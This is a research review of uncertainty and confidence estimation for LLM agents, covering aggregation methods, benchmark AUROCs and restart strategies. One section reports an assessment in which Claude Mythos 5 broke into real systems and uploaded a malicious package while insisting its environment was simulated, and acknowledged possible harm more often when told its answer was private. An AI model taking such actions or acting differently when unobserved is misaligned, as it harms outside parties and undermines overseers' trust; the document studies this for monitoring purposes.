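Neither probing the model nor questioning it directly reveals the belief behind a decision. A probe shows that the activations contain some information, but the model may not use it. Answering a question is a separate computation, which may draw on information that played no part in the move. Okcu and colleagues compared the two methods on 15 decisions. The model's answers were right about every neighbouring wall, while the probes' accuracy ranged from 73% to 100% depending on the direction.

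*Measuring Harness-Induced Belief Divergence in Multi-Step LLM Agents* (Yi and Song, 2027) compared six harnesses on eight coding tasks, keeping the task and model fixed in each comparison. One harness blocked risky commands before they ran, and another cut back on resource-intensive checks. The model read the record a harness gave it and forecast the state of the task, the likely failure, the constraints and the next action. It then extended the forecast for up to eight steps, using its previous forecast as input. On a scale from 0 to 1, the forecasts differed from those under an unfiltered harness by 0.39 to 0.48 on average.

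That figure is hard to interpret because the parts for constraints and recommended actions were close to their maximum in every comparison. The parts for forecasts of the task's state, failure and numbers are more informative. In the quarter of comparisons where these forecasts differed least, the recommended actions fell into different broad categories 28% of the time, compared with 59.5% in the quarter where the forecasts differed most.

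Yi and Song did not check the forecasts against the environment. If two forecasts contradict each other on a fact, at least one is wrong, but the study can't show which. *Agent-BRACE* (2026) makes this check in text-based games. It splits an agent's written beliefs into separate claims with labels such as "certain" or "probable" and compares each claim with the true state of the game.

Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, studied how training affects an agent's use of evidence. In one task, an agent questions a simulated patient to answer a multiple-choice medical question, scoring its confidence in each option as it goes. To test how much the patient's replies mattered, they replaced all of them with "Unknown". This cut the agent's accuracy from 41.25% to 30.50% before reinforcement learning, and from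 61.00% to 55.50% after training that rewarded only the final outcome. A measure of how consistently the agent kept to its initial judgement rose from 78.7 to 92.8.

Zou and colleagues conclude that the trained agent had become more stubborn. It may also have learned to infer more from the opening description of the case, leaving less for the patient's replies to add. They obtain the confidence scores by prompting, and say they don't assume that these match any internal belief. The models they trained were small, mostly with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

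### Agents that took real systems for a simulation

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes Claude models that broke into real systems during security tests. The prompts told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while repeatedly writing that its environment was simulated.

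Mythos 5's context, unlike the shop agent's, contained plenty of evidence against the false belief. Anthropic showed each tool output on its own to separate copies of the model and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be real. During the incident, the model clearly interpreted new evidence as coming from a real system in about 1% of its actions. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the copies were asked directly and the 1% counts only what the model wrote unprompted.

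Anthropic also paused the recorded run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model decided on the upload, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of its answers. Fewer than 200 actions later, the share was about 15%. It fell to almost zero after the first context compaction, then rose to about 40% after the second. Token probabilities would have come from the same model reading the same context, so the model could have assigned a high probability to a step that followed from "this is a simulation".

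A false belief does not fully explain what happened. When signs that the systems were real were added at one point in the run, the model said they might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about as often as before. It abandoned its original route to the upload only when the tool output included an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet. Anthropic attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness, and says it was too confident in an earlier report when it inferred what the models believed from what they wrote. Mythos 5 was also about twice as likely to acknowledge possible harm when told its answer would stay private.

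### Which errors token confidence can catch

Token confidence should fall when the context supports more than one action, for instance because an instruction is ambiguous or two passages point to different next steps. Okcu and colleagues found that it measures fairly well how strongly the model favors its first choice. When they added a sentence to the model's reasoning saying that its second choice was correct, the model always switched if its confidence had been below 0.7, but in only 62.5% of cases if it had been 0.95 or higher.

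A false observation can also raise entropy if it affects what the agent should do next. This may be why the false order status sometimes raised entropy in Xu and colleagues' experiment and the wrong payment identifier did not, since an order's status determines which actions the shop's policy allows. They cite earlier work in which entropy began rising midway through runs with faulty tools. Their own replays fixed the agent's actions and so excluded the retries and aimless steps that could cause such a rise in a live run.

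Entropy isn't reliably higher in failed runs, however. *AlphaDiana* (2026) compared correct and incorrect runs by one model, Gemma-4-31B-IT, on the same benchmark with different harnesses. With two harnesses, many incorrect runs were long and had low entropy. With a third, incorrect runs had higher entropy than correct ones. An alarm triggered by high entropy would work with the third harness but miss those long failures with the other two.

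Lowering an agent's confidence does not always improve its actions. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), an agent without safeguards gave wrong answers in 74.0% of cases where a data service silently returned a wrong result. Attaching a warning to suspect results lowered the agent's stated confidence, but the rate of wrong answers stayed close to 74%.

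In the migration, entropy may well rise when the agent first runs its code against the real database and gets a missing-column error. The context then contains two incompatible claims, and the agent has to choose between running the migration again and looking for a bug in its own code. By then, it has spent 30 steps building on the missing column.

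## Combining step-level uncertainties into a score for the whole run

An agent can be confident in a step that rests on a false belief, but the uncertainties of all the steps in a run might be more informative together than separately. The simplest combination, an average over the run, was a weak predictor of failure in Oh and colleagues' pilot study. Since 2024, researchers have tried other combinations, and several have added measurements that don't come from token probabilities, such as whether the agent is repeating itself.

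### The general form

Oh and colleagues start from the total uncertainty of everything that happens in a run. Entropy obeys a chain rule: the entropy of a sequence is the sum of the entropies of its parts, each measured given the parts before it. For a run, this gives

$$U(\text{run}) = U(x) + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\,U(a_t \mid h_{t-1}) + U(o_t \mid a_t, s_t)\,\big]$$

Here $x$ is the task, $a_t$ and $o_t$ are the action and observation at step $t$, $h_{t-1}$ is the history before that step, and $s_t$ is the state of the environment. The run's total uncertainty is the uncertainty about the task plus, at every step, the uncertainty about which action the agent will choose and what it will observe.

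Most methods include only the uncertainty about actions, because they can compute it from the agent's own token probabilities. Oh and colleagues tried to estimate the uncertainty of observations from the probabilities that the agent's model assigned to a simulated user's messages. These differed markedly from the probabilities assigned by the model that wrote the messages.

Even the full sum would miss the failed migration, because the script prints the same message whether or not the database kept the change.

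### What each operator assumes

The uncertainty about the action at step $t$ is $u_t$. An aggregation operator combines $u_1, \dots, u_T$ into one score. For example, run A might have uncertainties of 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1, while run B has 0.4 at all four steps. The product operator multiplies the step confidences, $1-u_t$, so a lower score means more risk.

| Operator | What it assumes about one bad step | Run A | Run B | Riskier |
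|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | It adds its own share of risk | 1.2 | 1.6 | B |
| Mean | Good steps can make up for it | 0.30 | 0.40 | B |
| Maximum | It decides the outcome alone | 0.90 | 0.40 | A |
| Last step | Any damage still shows at the end | 0.10 | 0.40 | B |
| Product of confidences | No later step can undo it | 0.07 | 0.13 | A |
| Weighted sum, half the weight on step 3 | Its effect depends on where it comes | 0.50 | 0.40 | A |

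If run A continues for 30 more steps with an uncertainty of 0.1 each, its mean falls to 0.12 while its maximum stays at 0.90. An average can therefore hide high uncertainty early in a run when many routine steps follow.

The product of the step confidences is the only one of these scores that looks like a probability of success. It extends the constant-rate formula to steps with different chances of failing, and still assumes that one failed step ruins the run. The product can be wrong even when every step is well calibrated, as Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) show with a coin example in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*. Suppose a single coin flip decides both steps of a run, and both succeed on heads and fail on tails. A confidence of 0.5 at each step is perfectly calibrated, and the product is 0.25, but the run succeeds half the time. If the second step succeeds on tails instead,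 the product is still 0.25, but the run never succeeds.

For two steps with success probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the true chance that both succeed is $p_1p_2$ plus the covariance of the two outcomes. Rahman and colleagues found that agents' mistakes cluster, so the covariance is usually positive and the product of calibrated confidences is too low. The product underestimates the true success rate even more when agents repair their mistakes.

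Directly testing which assumption fits real agents is hard. Only four of the 44 benchmarks that Oh and colleagues surveyed grade individual turns, so researchers mostly compare a run's score with its final outcome.

### Giving some steps more weight

SAUP (Situation Awareness Uncertainty Propagation) gives more weight to steps where the agent seems to have strayed from the task. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, use a weighted root mean square:

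$$U = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(w_t u_t)^2}$$

Squaring makes large values count for more than they would in a mean. The weight $w_t$ depends on two distances, one between the question and the agent's work so far, and the other between its latest action and the result. A small language model trained on reading comprehension measures both. In the simple version, the weight is the sum of the two distances. In the full version, a hidden Markov model, which infers an unobserved condition from a series of measurements, estimates whether the agent is on track, somewhat off or far off. People have to label runs to train this model.

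Zhao and colleagues tested SAUP on agents that answered questions with the help of a search tool, using three models and three sets of questions. Averaged over the nine combinations, the AUROC was 0.63 for token-level uncertainty from a single step, 0.65 for a plain mean over all steps, 0.67 for an unweighted root mean square, 0.73 for the simple weights and 0.74 for the full method. The hand-labelled runs therefore added only about 0.01. Most of the gain from weighting came from StrategyQA, a set of 229 yes-or-no questions, where the full method improved on the unweighted version by 0.15, compared with about 0.03 on the other two sets.

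UProp addresses a different weakness of step-level measures, which is that a step can look certain only because an earlier choice settled it. Suppose the shop agent is equally likely to store currencies in a new column or a new table. Whichever it picks, the code that follows looks certain, yet that code would differ between repeated runs. Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, split the uncertainty of decision $y_t$ accordingly:

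$$H(y_t \mid x) = H(y_t \mid y_{1:t-1}, x) + \sum_{i=1}^{t-1} I(y_t; y_i \mid y_{i+1:t-1}, x)$$

The entropy on the right is the intrinsic uncertainty, which remains once the earlier decisions are known. The sum is the inherited uncertainty. Each $I$ is a mutual information, which measures how much knowing an earlier decision reduces the uncertainty about this one. In the example, the later code has almost no intrinsic uncertainty but inherits $\ln 2$, or about 0.69.

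UProp estimates how much uncertainty each step inherits from earlier decisions, because calculating this exactly would mean exploring every possible run. It samples ten runs, with ten alternative decisions at each step, and compares the alternatives with the decision taken as strings of text. If they closely resemble that decision, later steps inherit little uncertainty from it.

The inherited part grows with the length of the run, so Duan and colleagues add a correction. With $i_t$ for the intrinsic part and $e_t$ for the inherited part, they divide the total by the sum of $1 + e_t/i_t$ over the steps. For each sampled run, this works out as

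$$U = \frac{\sum_t \sigma_t\, i_t}{\sum_t \sigma_t}, \qquad \sigma_t = 1 + \frac{e_t}{i_t}$$

The corrected score is a weighted mean of the intrinsic uncertainties, and inherited uncertainty affects only the weights, so the correction can defeat its purpose by lowering the score. If ten confident steps follow the choice between column and table, each with an intrinsic uncertainty of 0.01, the published formula gives each of them a weight of 70. The score is then 0.01, lower than the plain mean of 0.07.

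UProp still did better than the other methods in most tests. On Linux tasks from the AgentBench benchmark, its AUROC averaged 0.771 over five models, against 0.748 for the baseline with the highest average. On StrategyQA it was 0.628 against 0.593. But UProp needs 3,000 sampled decisions for a 30-step task, and the agent has to carry out the task ten times, so a shop would need ten copies of its database.

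### Looking for the worst moment

TRACER assumes that a few bad moments decide a conversation. Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, compute up to four signals at each step and keep the largest:

$$r_t = \max\{\,U_t,\ \alpha D_{\text{rep}},\ \beta D_{\text{tool}},\ \gamma D_{\text{user}}\,\}$$

- $U_t$ is the average surprisal (negative log-probability) of the words that carry content. It leaves out common words, highly predictable tokens and bare numbers.
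- $D_{\text{rep}}$ measures repetition. It multiplies similarity in meaning by overlap in wording, so listing several different products doesn't count as a loop.
- $D_{\text{tool}}$ is the difference in meaning between a tool call and its result.
- $D_{\text{user}}$ is the difference in meaning between the agent's message and the user's reply.

The score for the run combines the highest $r_t$ with the average $r_t$ over the riskiest fraction of steps. Tayebati and colleagues tune the weights of these two terms on separate runs.

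Some of these choices limit what TRACER can detect. Because it ignores bare numbers, it can miss customer service mistakes such as a wrong order number. Its comparison of a call with its result also depends on their topics, so "Migration complete" may match a migration command even if the migration was a mistake.

On τ²-bench, with three models and three domains, TRACER had the highest AUROC in all nine settings. It averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning, and 0.56 for SAUP. Adding the four signals together instead of taking the largest lowered TRACER's average to 0.70. With only the agent's own signals, TRACER averaged 0.65. This last figure is more relevant to coding agents, which may work for hours without user input.

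### Following the links between steps

RUPA (Relational Uncertainty Propagation for Agents) treats a run as a network of linked events. In *From Sequence to Structure* (2026), Ma, Cao and colleagues connect each step to earlier ones that it repeats, extends or responds to. Repetition gets the strongest link by default (0.95), a response to an error message gets 0.85, and merely coming next gets 0.35. Links weaken with distance. With the default settings, the risk at a step is

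$$R_t = u_t + 0.7\,G_t + 0.3\,m_t$$

where $G_t$ is a weighted average of the risk at the linked steps, plus a penalty for straying from the task, and $m_t$ is an average of all earlier risk that favours recent steps. For the agent's own steps, $u_t$ is entropy. For tool results, it reflects visible trouble such as failed calls, empty replies and contradictions. A false success message shows none of these.

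With MiniMax-M2.7, one of the models Ma and colleagues tested, the full method had an AUROC of 0.718. Replacing the links with random ones reduced it to 0.681, so the specific links matter. Among GAIA runs with similarly low entropy, token-based measures were at chance, while RUPA had an AUROC of about 0.85. This suggests that repetition and tool errors can expose some failures in runs that look confident throughout.

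### Letting finished runs choose the formula

Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC) learns from labelled runs how to combine the steps. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, reduce the token probabilities of a run to 48 numbers. These describe how confidence changes between steps, how much it varies within a step, what it is like at the start and end, and how long the run and its steps are. Logistic regression then turns the 48 numbers $\mathbf{z}$ into a probability of success:

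$$C = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot \mathbf{z} + b)}}$$

Zhang and colleagues chose such a simple model because labelled runs are scarce. With 100 to 400 runs, it was more accurate and more stable than neural networks trained on the same task.

HTC modestly improved the ranking of runs. On graduate-level science questions, its AUROC was 0.706, compared with 0.649 for average token confidence over the run. It improved calibration more. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, its expected calibration error (the average gap between predicted and observed success rates) was 0.031, compared with 0.433 for the best baseline.

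Much of that improvement may come from learning how rarely the agent succeeds on the exam. When Zhang and colleagues trained HTC on easier exam questions and applied it to Humanity's Last Exam, it still ranked runs equally well, with an AUROC of 0.645, but its calibration error rose to 0.504, which made its probabilities too inaccurate to use. Calibration carried over better when the training data was broader. A version trained on seven other benchmarks had a calibration error of 0.118 on GAIA, slightly lower than a version trained on GAIA itself, although it ranked runs less well.

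### Longer runs look riskier

A product of step confidences shrinks as a run gets longer. An agent that is 95% confident at every step scores 0.60 after 10 steps and 0.13 after 40. The sum and maximum of step uncertainties also tend to rise with run length. If the uncertainties are pure noise, a 40-step run will have a higher maximum than a 10-step run 80% of the time. If failed runs took 40 steps and successful ones took 10, the maximum would therefore predict failure with an AUROC of 0.8, even though the uncertainties contained no information about the steps.

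Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, tested how much of the apparent predictive power of the product of step confidences comes from run length. GPT-5.1 stated its confidence at every step under three prompting methods, one of which also asked whether the user's request was fully specified. It attempted 100 tasks per benchmark with each method. Matsnev then replaced the stated confidences with random numbers between 0 and 1, keeping the number of steps in each run the same, and averaged the results over 50 sets of random numbers. Matsnev also tried 1 divided by the number of steps as a substitute. The table gives the range of AUROC across the three prompting methods.

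| Score | ALFWorld | WebShop | REAL (simulated websites) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of stated confidences | 0.90–0.96 | 0.78–0.88 | 0.46–0.66 |
| Product of random numbers | 0.92–0.94 | 0.71–0.81 | 0.40–0.54 |
| 1 / number of steps | 0.96–0.99 | 0.74–0.84 | 0.38–0.53 |

On ALFWorld, the step count predicted failure better than the product, which looked like an excellent predictor on its own. On WebShop, adding the stated confidences improved on the step count alone by 0.02 to 0.05. On REAL, the step count did not help predict failure, and the product predicted it only under the method that also included a question about the request.

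The test apparently used the plain product, although Matsnev's formula takes its $T$-th root. Taking the root should largely remove the effect of length, because the $T$-th root of a product of $T$ random numbers tends towards 0.37 in both short and long runs. Random numbers could therefore hardly have reached 0.92 if the test had used the root.

Run length predicts failure on ALFWorld, where a run ends when the agent completes the task or runs out of turns. Length can also reflect how hard the task is. But the final length is known only once the run is over. Length can't help a live monitor compare runs at step 20, because all of them have 20 steps at that point.

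Some of the newer methods still have this problem. HTC includes the number of steps among its 48 inputs. RUPA's published formula adds each step's uncertainty to an average of earlier risk, so if the uncertainty stays at 0.1, the score is 0.1 at the first step and 0.2 at the second, and then tends to keep rising.

But run length can't explain everything RUPA detects. Ma and colleagues had agents sample several actions at each step and take the one with the lowest risk score, so the scores they compared came from the same point in a run. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Qwen3.5-27B solved 10.5% of tasks choosing among the actions at random, 14.1% choosing by entropy and 21.3% choosing by RUPA. Avoiding repeated commands may account for much of this gain.

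### The methods on the same benchmarks

Ma and colleagues also ran several of the earlier methods on the same three benchmarks with six open models. These are the AUROCs averaged over the models:

| Method | τ²-bench | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | GAIA | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Sequence probability | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| UProp | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
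| SAUP | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| TRACER | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| RUPA | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.71 |

In a comparison run by RUPA's developers, UProp, SAUP and TRACER scored almost the same, only about 0.03 better than entropy. TRACER had beaten SAUP by 0.16 on τ²-bench in Tayebati and colleagues' own tests, but here that lead disappeared. The two groups used different models, but that alone should not erase so large a lead. RUPA did best in 14 of the 18 combinations of model and benchmark, though its lead could also shrink when another group tests it, as TRACER's did.

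The choice of model mattered more than the choice of method. RUPA averaged 0.86 on Gemma 4 31B and 0.58 on GPT-OSS-120B, and even plain entropy reached 0.81 on Gemma.

In their standard form, all these methods use token probabilities, which most frontier models don't consistently provide, according to Oh and colleagues. For such models, the alternative that takes the least compute is to ask the model to state its confidence at each step. Lin and colleagues tested stated confidence on four models in runs of up to 50 steps, and it did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. They also checked calibration separately at successive points in the runs and found overconfidence at late steps that did not show up when they pooled all the points.

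## When during a run confidence starts to predict failure

An agent can judge its answer once it has finished a task, but partway through it has only a plan and partial results to judge. In *Last Step Matters*, Li and colleagues measured how much difference this makes in web research. Five open models, with 27 billion to a trillion parameters, each attempted 646 questions eight times, for a total of about 26,000 runs. The agents could search Google and read web pages, with at most 80 tool calls per run. The questions came from BrowseComp (a set whose answers are hard to find on the web), its Chinese counterpart, and Humanity's Last Exam.

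The agent stated its confidence between 0 and 100 at every step. Li and colleagues also computed four measures from the token probabilities: perplexity (a rescaled average surprisal), entropy, and the highest surprisal and entropy of any single token.

### A jump at the last step

Confidence stated at the final step predicted failure well, with a mean AUROC of 0.85 across the 15 model-benchmark combinations. The best token measure, the highest token entropy in the run, averaged about 0.70.

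To see when the signal appeared, Li and colleagues took runs of at least 11 steps and computed the AUROC for predicting failure at every 10% of the run. The mean AUROCs were at most 0.60 halfway through and still below 0.70 at 90%. Using the lowest confidence so far instead of the latest raised the halfway figure only from 0.60 to 0.62, and classifiers that combined all five measures did no better than stated confidence alone.

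Suppose an alarm flags any run whose confidence is below 80%. At the halfway point, 68% of the flagged runs would go on to fail, compared with 62% of all runs. At the end, 95% of the flagged runs would be failures, but the alarm would miss more than half of the runs that failed.

### Path switching

Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to path switching, in which an agent abandons one line of search for another. Low confidence in a line of search does not predict the outcome well if the agent is about to drop that line. In one example, an agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It searched for ambassadors, then for laureates, then for both together, and its confidence fell from 70% to 55%. Then it opened the right page, and its confidence rose to 85% and eventually 95%.

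The researchers detected switches by searching the runs for phrases that announce a change of approach. They found at least one switch in 87% of BrowseComp runs, 70% of runs on the Chinese version and 37% on Humanity's Last Exam, with averages of 8.5, 4.7 and 1.3 per run. The true numbers are probably higher, because the search missed about a quarter of the switches that people marked in a sample.

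The rank correlation between confidence and correctness stayed below 0.15 in the five steps before the last switch, but was between 0.3 and 0.5 five steps after it. When Li and colleagues grouped one model's BrowseComp questions by difficulty, the AUROC rose in both groups, from 0.49 to 0.74 on hard questions and from 0.57 to 0.77 on easy ones, so hard questions don't explain the change. When the answer was right, confidence at the final step was 15 points above its average over the first 70% of the run, compared with 6 points below that average when the answer was wrong.

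However, the steps after the last switch are also closer to the end of the run, where confidence becomes more informative anyway, so this comparison can't show that switching is the cause. A live monitor also can't identify the last switch when it happens.

Coding tasks provide some independent support. An agent that edits files can't change direction as freely as one that only reads web pages. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, half of the runs contained a switch, and the AUROC halfway through a run was between 0.66 and 0.78 for three models. But coding and research tasks differ in many other ways, and the AUROC may also be higher because some coding tasks are obviously easier than others.

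The wording of the question may matter too. In the main experiments, the agent estimated how likely its next tool call was to turn up relevant information, not how likely the run was to succeed. Two other prompts, tested on one model, asked for the probability that the current path would lead to the right answer, and the signal was again weak until the end. None of the prompts asked how likely the run was to succeed if the agent could still change direction, which is what a supervisor would want to know.

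### What "halfway" means

Li and colleagues express progress as a share of each run's final length, which is unknown until the run ends. At the halfway point, a run that ends after 20 steps is at step 10, and one that ends after 60 is at step 30. If failed runs are longer and confidence falls slightly at every step in every run, failed runs will look less confident at the halfway point even if confidence contains no information about the outcome.

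In that case the early AUROC is too high, and a live monitor would score below 0.60. If confidence rose at every step, the raw score's early AUROC would be too low, but a trained classifier could exploit either pattern. The classifiers in this study gained nothing from it. The early result is therefore more likely to be too high than too low, which strengthens the conclusion that early confidence is a weak signal.

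In the same study, a second model, GLM-5.1, read the first part of GLM-4.7's BrowseComp runs and looked for repeated failed searches. At the halfway point its AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.56 for stated confidence. This result is promising, but the same bias makes it harder to interpret, because an agent at step 30 has had more chances to repeat a failed search than one at step 10.

Comparing runs at the same step avoids the problem. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) did this with a 7-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld. Over all steps, the step number alone predicted the outcome better than stated confidence did. Over the first three steps, the step number was no better than chance, while stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.69. Stated confidence therefore carried some early signal, though much of it reflected which tasks were hard.

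### Pausing to reflect or starting again

If confidence is informative only at the end of a run, the natural time to act on it is afterward. Li and colleagues tested this by comparing two existing methods.

The first method comes from *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026). When the agent's confidence drops below a threshold, it stops, samples several new actions that address its stated doubts, and takes the one with the most confidence and agreement behind it. In the paper's own tests, the full method raised the success rate from 64% to 74% on ALFWorld and from 29% to 43% on WebShop.

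*BrowseConf* (Ou, Li and colleagues, 2025) checks the agent's confidence only at the end of a run. If confidence is too low, the agent starts again from scratch with an instruction to find a different answer, up to ten times. This raised the accuracy of gpt-oss-120b on BrowseComp from 33.8% to 54.5%, with an average of 3.9 attempts per question. A majority vote over ten attempts reached 47.5%. Restarting without mentioning the earlier answers reached 52.1%, so most of the gain came from trying again when confidence was low.

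Li and colleagues ran both methods on their three benchmarks with two models. They counted every step, including those in reflection and abandoned attempts. For a similar number of steps, restarting was more accurate in all six combinations of benchmark and model.

The methods in this comparison differ in both what they do and when they do it. The experiment didn't test restarting low-confidence runs at the halfway point, so it can't show that early restarts are worse than late ones. Reflection may also have been at a disadvantage because it triggered too often, since its threshold was 80% and the agents' average confidence at the halfway point was 77%. Reflection may also weaken the signal it relies on. Zhang and colleagues found that it often raised confidence more in failed runs than in successful ones, partly because the successful runs had started out with higher confidence.

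Restarting is also unusually easy in web research, because a failed attempt leaves nothing behind. If the shop agent restarted, it would find 30 steps' worth of code for a column that doesn't exist, unless someone had restored the files first.

### Good ranking with inflated numbers

The restarts worked even though the agents were very overconfident. Halfway through a run in Li and colleagues' study, the agents' average confidence was 77%, but their success rate was only 31%. By the end, their average confidence had fallen to 65%, which was still far too high.

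Deciding whether to restart a run requires only a confidence cut-off that separates successful runs from failed ones. Suppose 30 of 100 runs succeed, and the agent states 98% confidence in each successful run and 90% in each failed one. Its average confidence is about 92%, which is 62 points too high, but its AUROC is a perfect 1.0. Anyone with a record of past runs could set the cut-off at 95% and catch every failure.

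Ou and colleagues found a less clear version of this pattern. DeepSeek-V3.1 was right only 53% of the time when it stated a confidence of 90% to 94%, and its accuracy was close to zero when it stated less than 70%. A user who takes "90%" literally will accept many wrong answers. The researchers chose their cut-off using a separate set of questions, and it may not suit another model or kind of task.

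### Asking a model to judge its own work

In software engineering, agents' self-assessment can be both overconfident and poor at ranking successful runs above failed ones. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave agents 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which typically require changes to several files. A separate copy of the same model estimated the chance of success before, during and after the work. It saw the task and the existing code before the work, the run so far during it, and the finished patch (the set of code changes) afterwards. The table gives the average estimate, with the AUROC in brackets.

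| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Before the work | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| A quarter of the way | 67% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 58% (0.62) |
| Halfway | 63% (0.51) | 80% (0.64) | 37% (0.52) |
| Three quarters | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
| After the work | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
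| After, looking for bugs | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |

Estimates of success fell by nearly the same amount during runs that succeeded and runs that failed. Three quarters of the way through, Claude's average estimate had fallen to 17%, below its true success rate, yet a copy that saw the finished patch gave 61%. The estimates seem to have depended more on what the copy saw than on whether the work was correct.

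For the last row, Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewer to look for bugs before giving an estimate, which lowered the averages by 12 to 15 points. With GPT, the estimates fell by 11 points on working patches and 12 on broken ones, so subtracting a constant would have done about as well. With Gemini they fell by 5 points on working patches and 18 on broken ones, and with Claude by 8 and 16. These larger drops on broken patches suggest that the search found real faults, though neither difference is statistically significant. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave a one-line fix an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer noticed that another function would still leave out the new field and gave the patch 25%, and it did fail.

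In data analysis, researchers can run a different test by repeating an analysis many times and seeing how much the conclusion varies. Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, had an agent answer yes-or-no research questions about 11 datasets on a scale from 0 to 100. It analysed each dataset 100 times, as well as 100 versions with the values in every column shuffled to remove any real relationship. A supervising agent read each analysis and estimated how many of 100 repeats would give a more positive answer.

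The rank correlation between these estimates and the actual shares was 0.34 on the real data and 0.18 on the shuffled data. Most estimates were between 30 and 70. A reviewer with no idea how typical a conclusion was should guess about 50, so this pattern looks more like ignorance than overconfidence. The test also measures only whether a conclusion is stable, and an agent can reach the same wrong conclusion every time.

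### When a review beats a forecast

In Kaddour and colleagues' study, the forecast ranked tasks slightly better than the ordinary review of finished work for all three models, even though the reviewer has more information. With only 22 to 35 successes per model, the differences could be chance.

A larger study, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025), found mixed results. It asked ten models for their confidence after every tool call on 499 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and again after submission. The last estimate had a significantly higher AUROC than the first for only four models. For the Claude Sonnet models, the AUROC rose in the early steps, as confidence grew quickly in runs that would succeed. It then fell below its starting value as confidence slowly grew in the failing runs too. Several of these models improved markedly when asked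 to reflect on their submitted work.

Reviews did better in simulated household tasks. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models, including versions of GPT-6.1 and Claude 5.5, on 100 tasks such as finding and eating a piece of bread. The models predicted which of a task's requirements they would meet, and later judged which ones they had met. All eight were more accurate afterwards, though they still generally overestimated what they had done. Confidence separated right judgements from wrong ones better after the task than before it, as measured by AUROC, in only five of the eight. This AUROC measures something different from the other AUROCs reported here, because a model that correctly reports its own failure counts as right.

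Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in what the reviewer can check. A household agent can see whether the bread is still on the floor. A research agent can compare a candidate answer with every clue in a BrowseComp question, but questions in Humanity's Last Exam often have no such clues. Li and colleagues found that the final AUROC averaged 0.89 on BrowseComp and 0.79 on Humanity's Last Exam. Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers could read the code but not run it, so a patch that looked plausible was hard to fault.

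The kind of tool also affects how confident a model is when it is wrong. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) examined questions that a 3-billion-parameter model got wrong both with and without tools. Training the model to search the web raised its average confidence on one set of factual questions from 88% to 95%. Training it to run code lowered its average confidence on a set of contest mathematics problems from 97% to 87%. A search usually returns something that looks relevant, whereas a program can crash or print a number that contradicts the model's reasoning.

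## Learned estimates of progress and value

Anyone who runs agents regularly builds up a store of finished runs, each ending in a pass or a fail. Instead of asking the agent how confident it is, a developer can train a second model on those records to forecast how a new run will end. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, define what such a model should output. If $Y = 1$ means that the run succeeds and $h_t$ is the prefix up to step $t$, the target is

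$$q_t = \Pr(Y = 1 \mid h_t)$$

The value of a prefix is the share of runs that would succeed if the same agent continued from that prefix many times. A different agent would have a different value from the same prefix. Zhao and Yu in effect measured two values for a student's states when they had a teacher model take over from them, and the teacher's value was higher on average.

Value also depends on what the prefix includes. In the earlier example of 100 shop runs with identical contexts, the currency column existed in 30. Suppose the agent goes on to succeed in 90% of the runs where the column exists and 10% of those where it doesn't. Given only the text, the value is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34 in all 100 runs, and a forecaster can do no better than predict that. Someone who restored a copy of one run's database and restarted the agent there would instead measure 0.9 if the column exists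 and 0.1 if it doesn't.

### Three ways to learn a value

The easiest method is to label every prefix of a finished run with the run's final outcome and train a classifier on the labeled prefixes. A prefix with a value of 0.4 gets the label 1 in some runs and 0 in others, and with enough similar prefixes the labels average out to 0.4. A 30-step run supplies 30 examples, but they all share one outcome, so they carry far less information than 30 separate runs would.

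Engineers can directly measure the value $q$ of a prefix, which is the probability that the agent succeeds from that point. They save the environment there, let the agent continue $n$ times, and calculate the fraction of runs that succeed. The standard error is $\sqrt{q(1-q)/n}$, which is 0.125 for 16 restarts when $q = 0.5$. Restarting takes a lot of computation and requires an environment that can return to an earlier state. OmegaPRM, a method for mathematical reasoning, reduces the computation by using binary search to find where a solution went wrong. On a 32-step run, binary search needs restarts from about five prefixes instead of 32.

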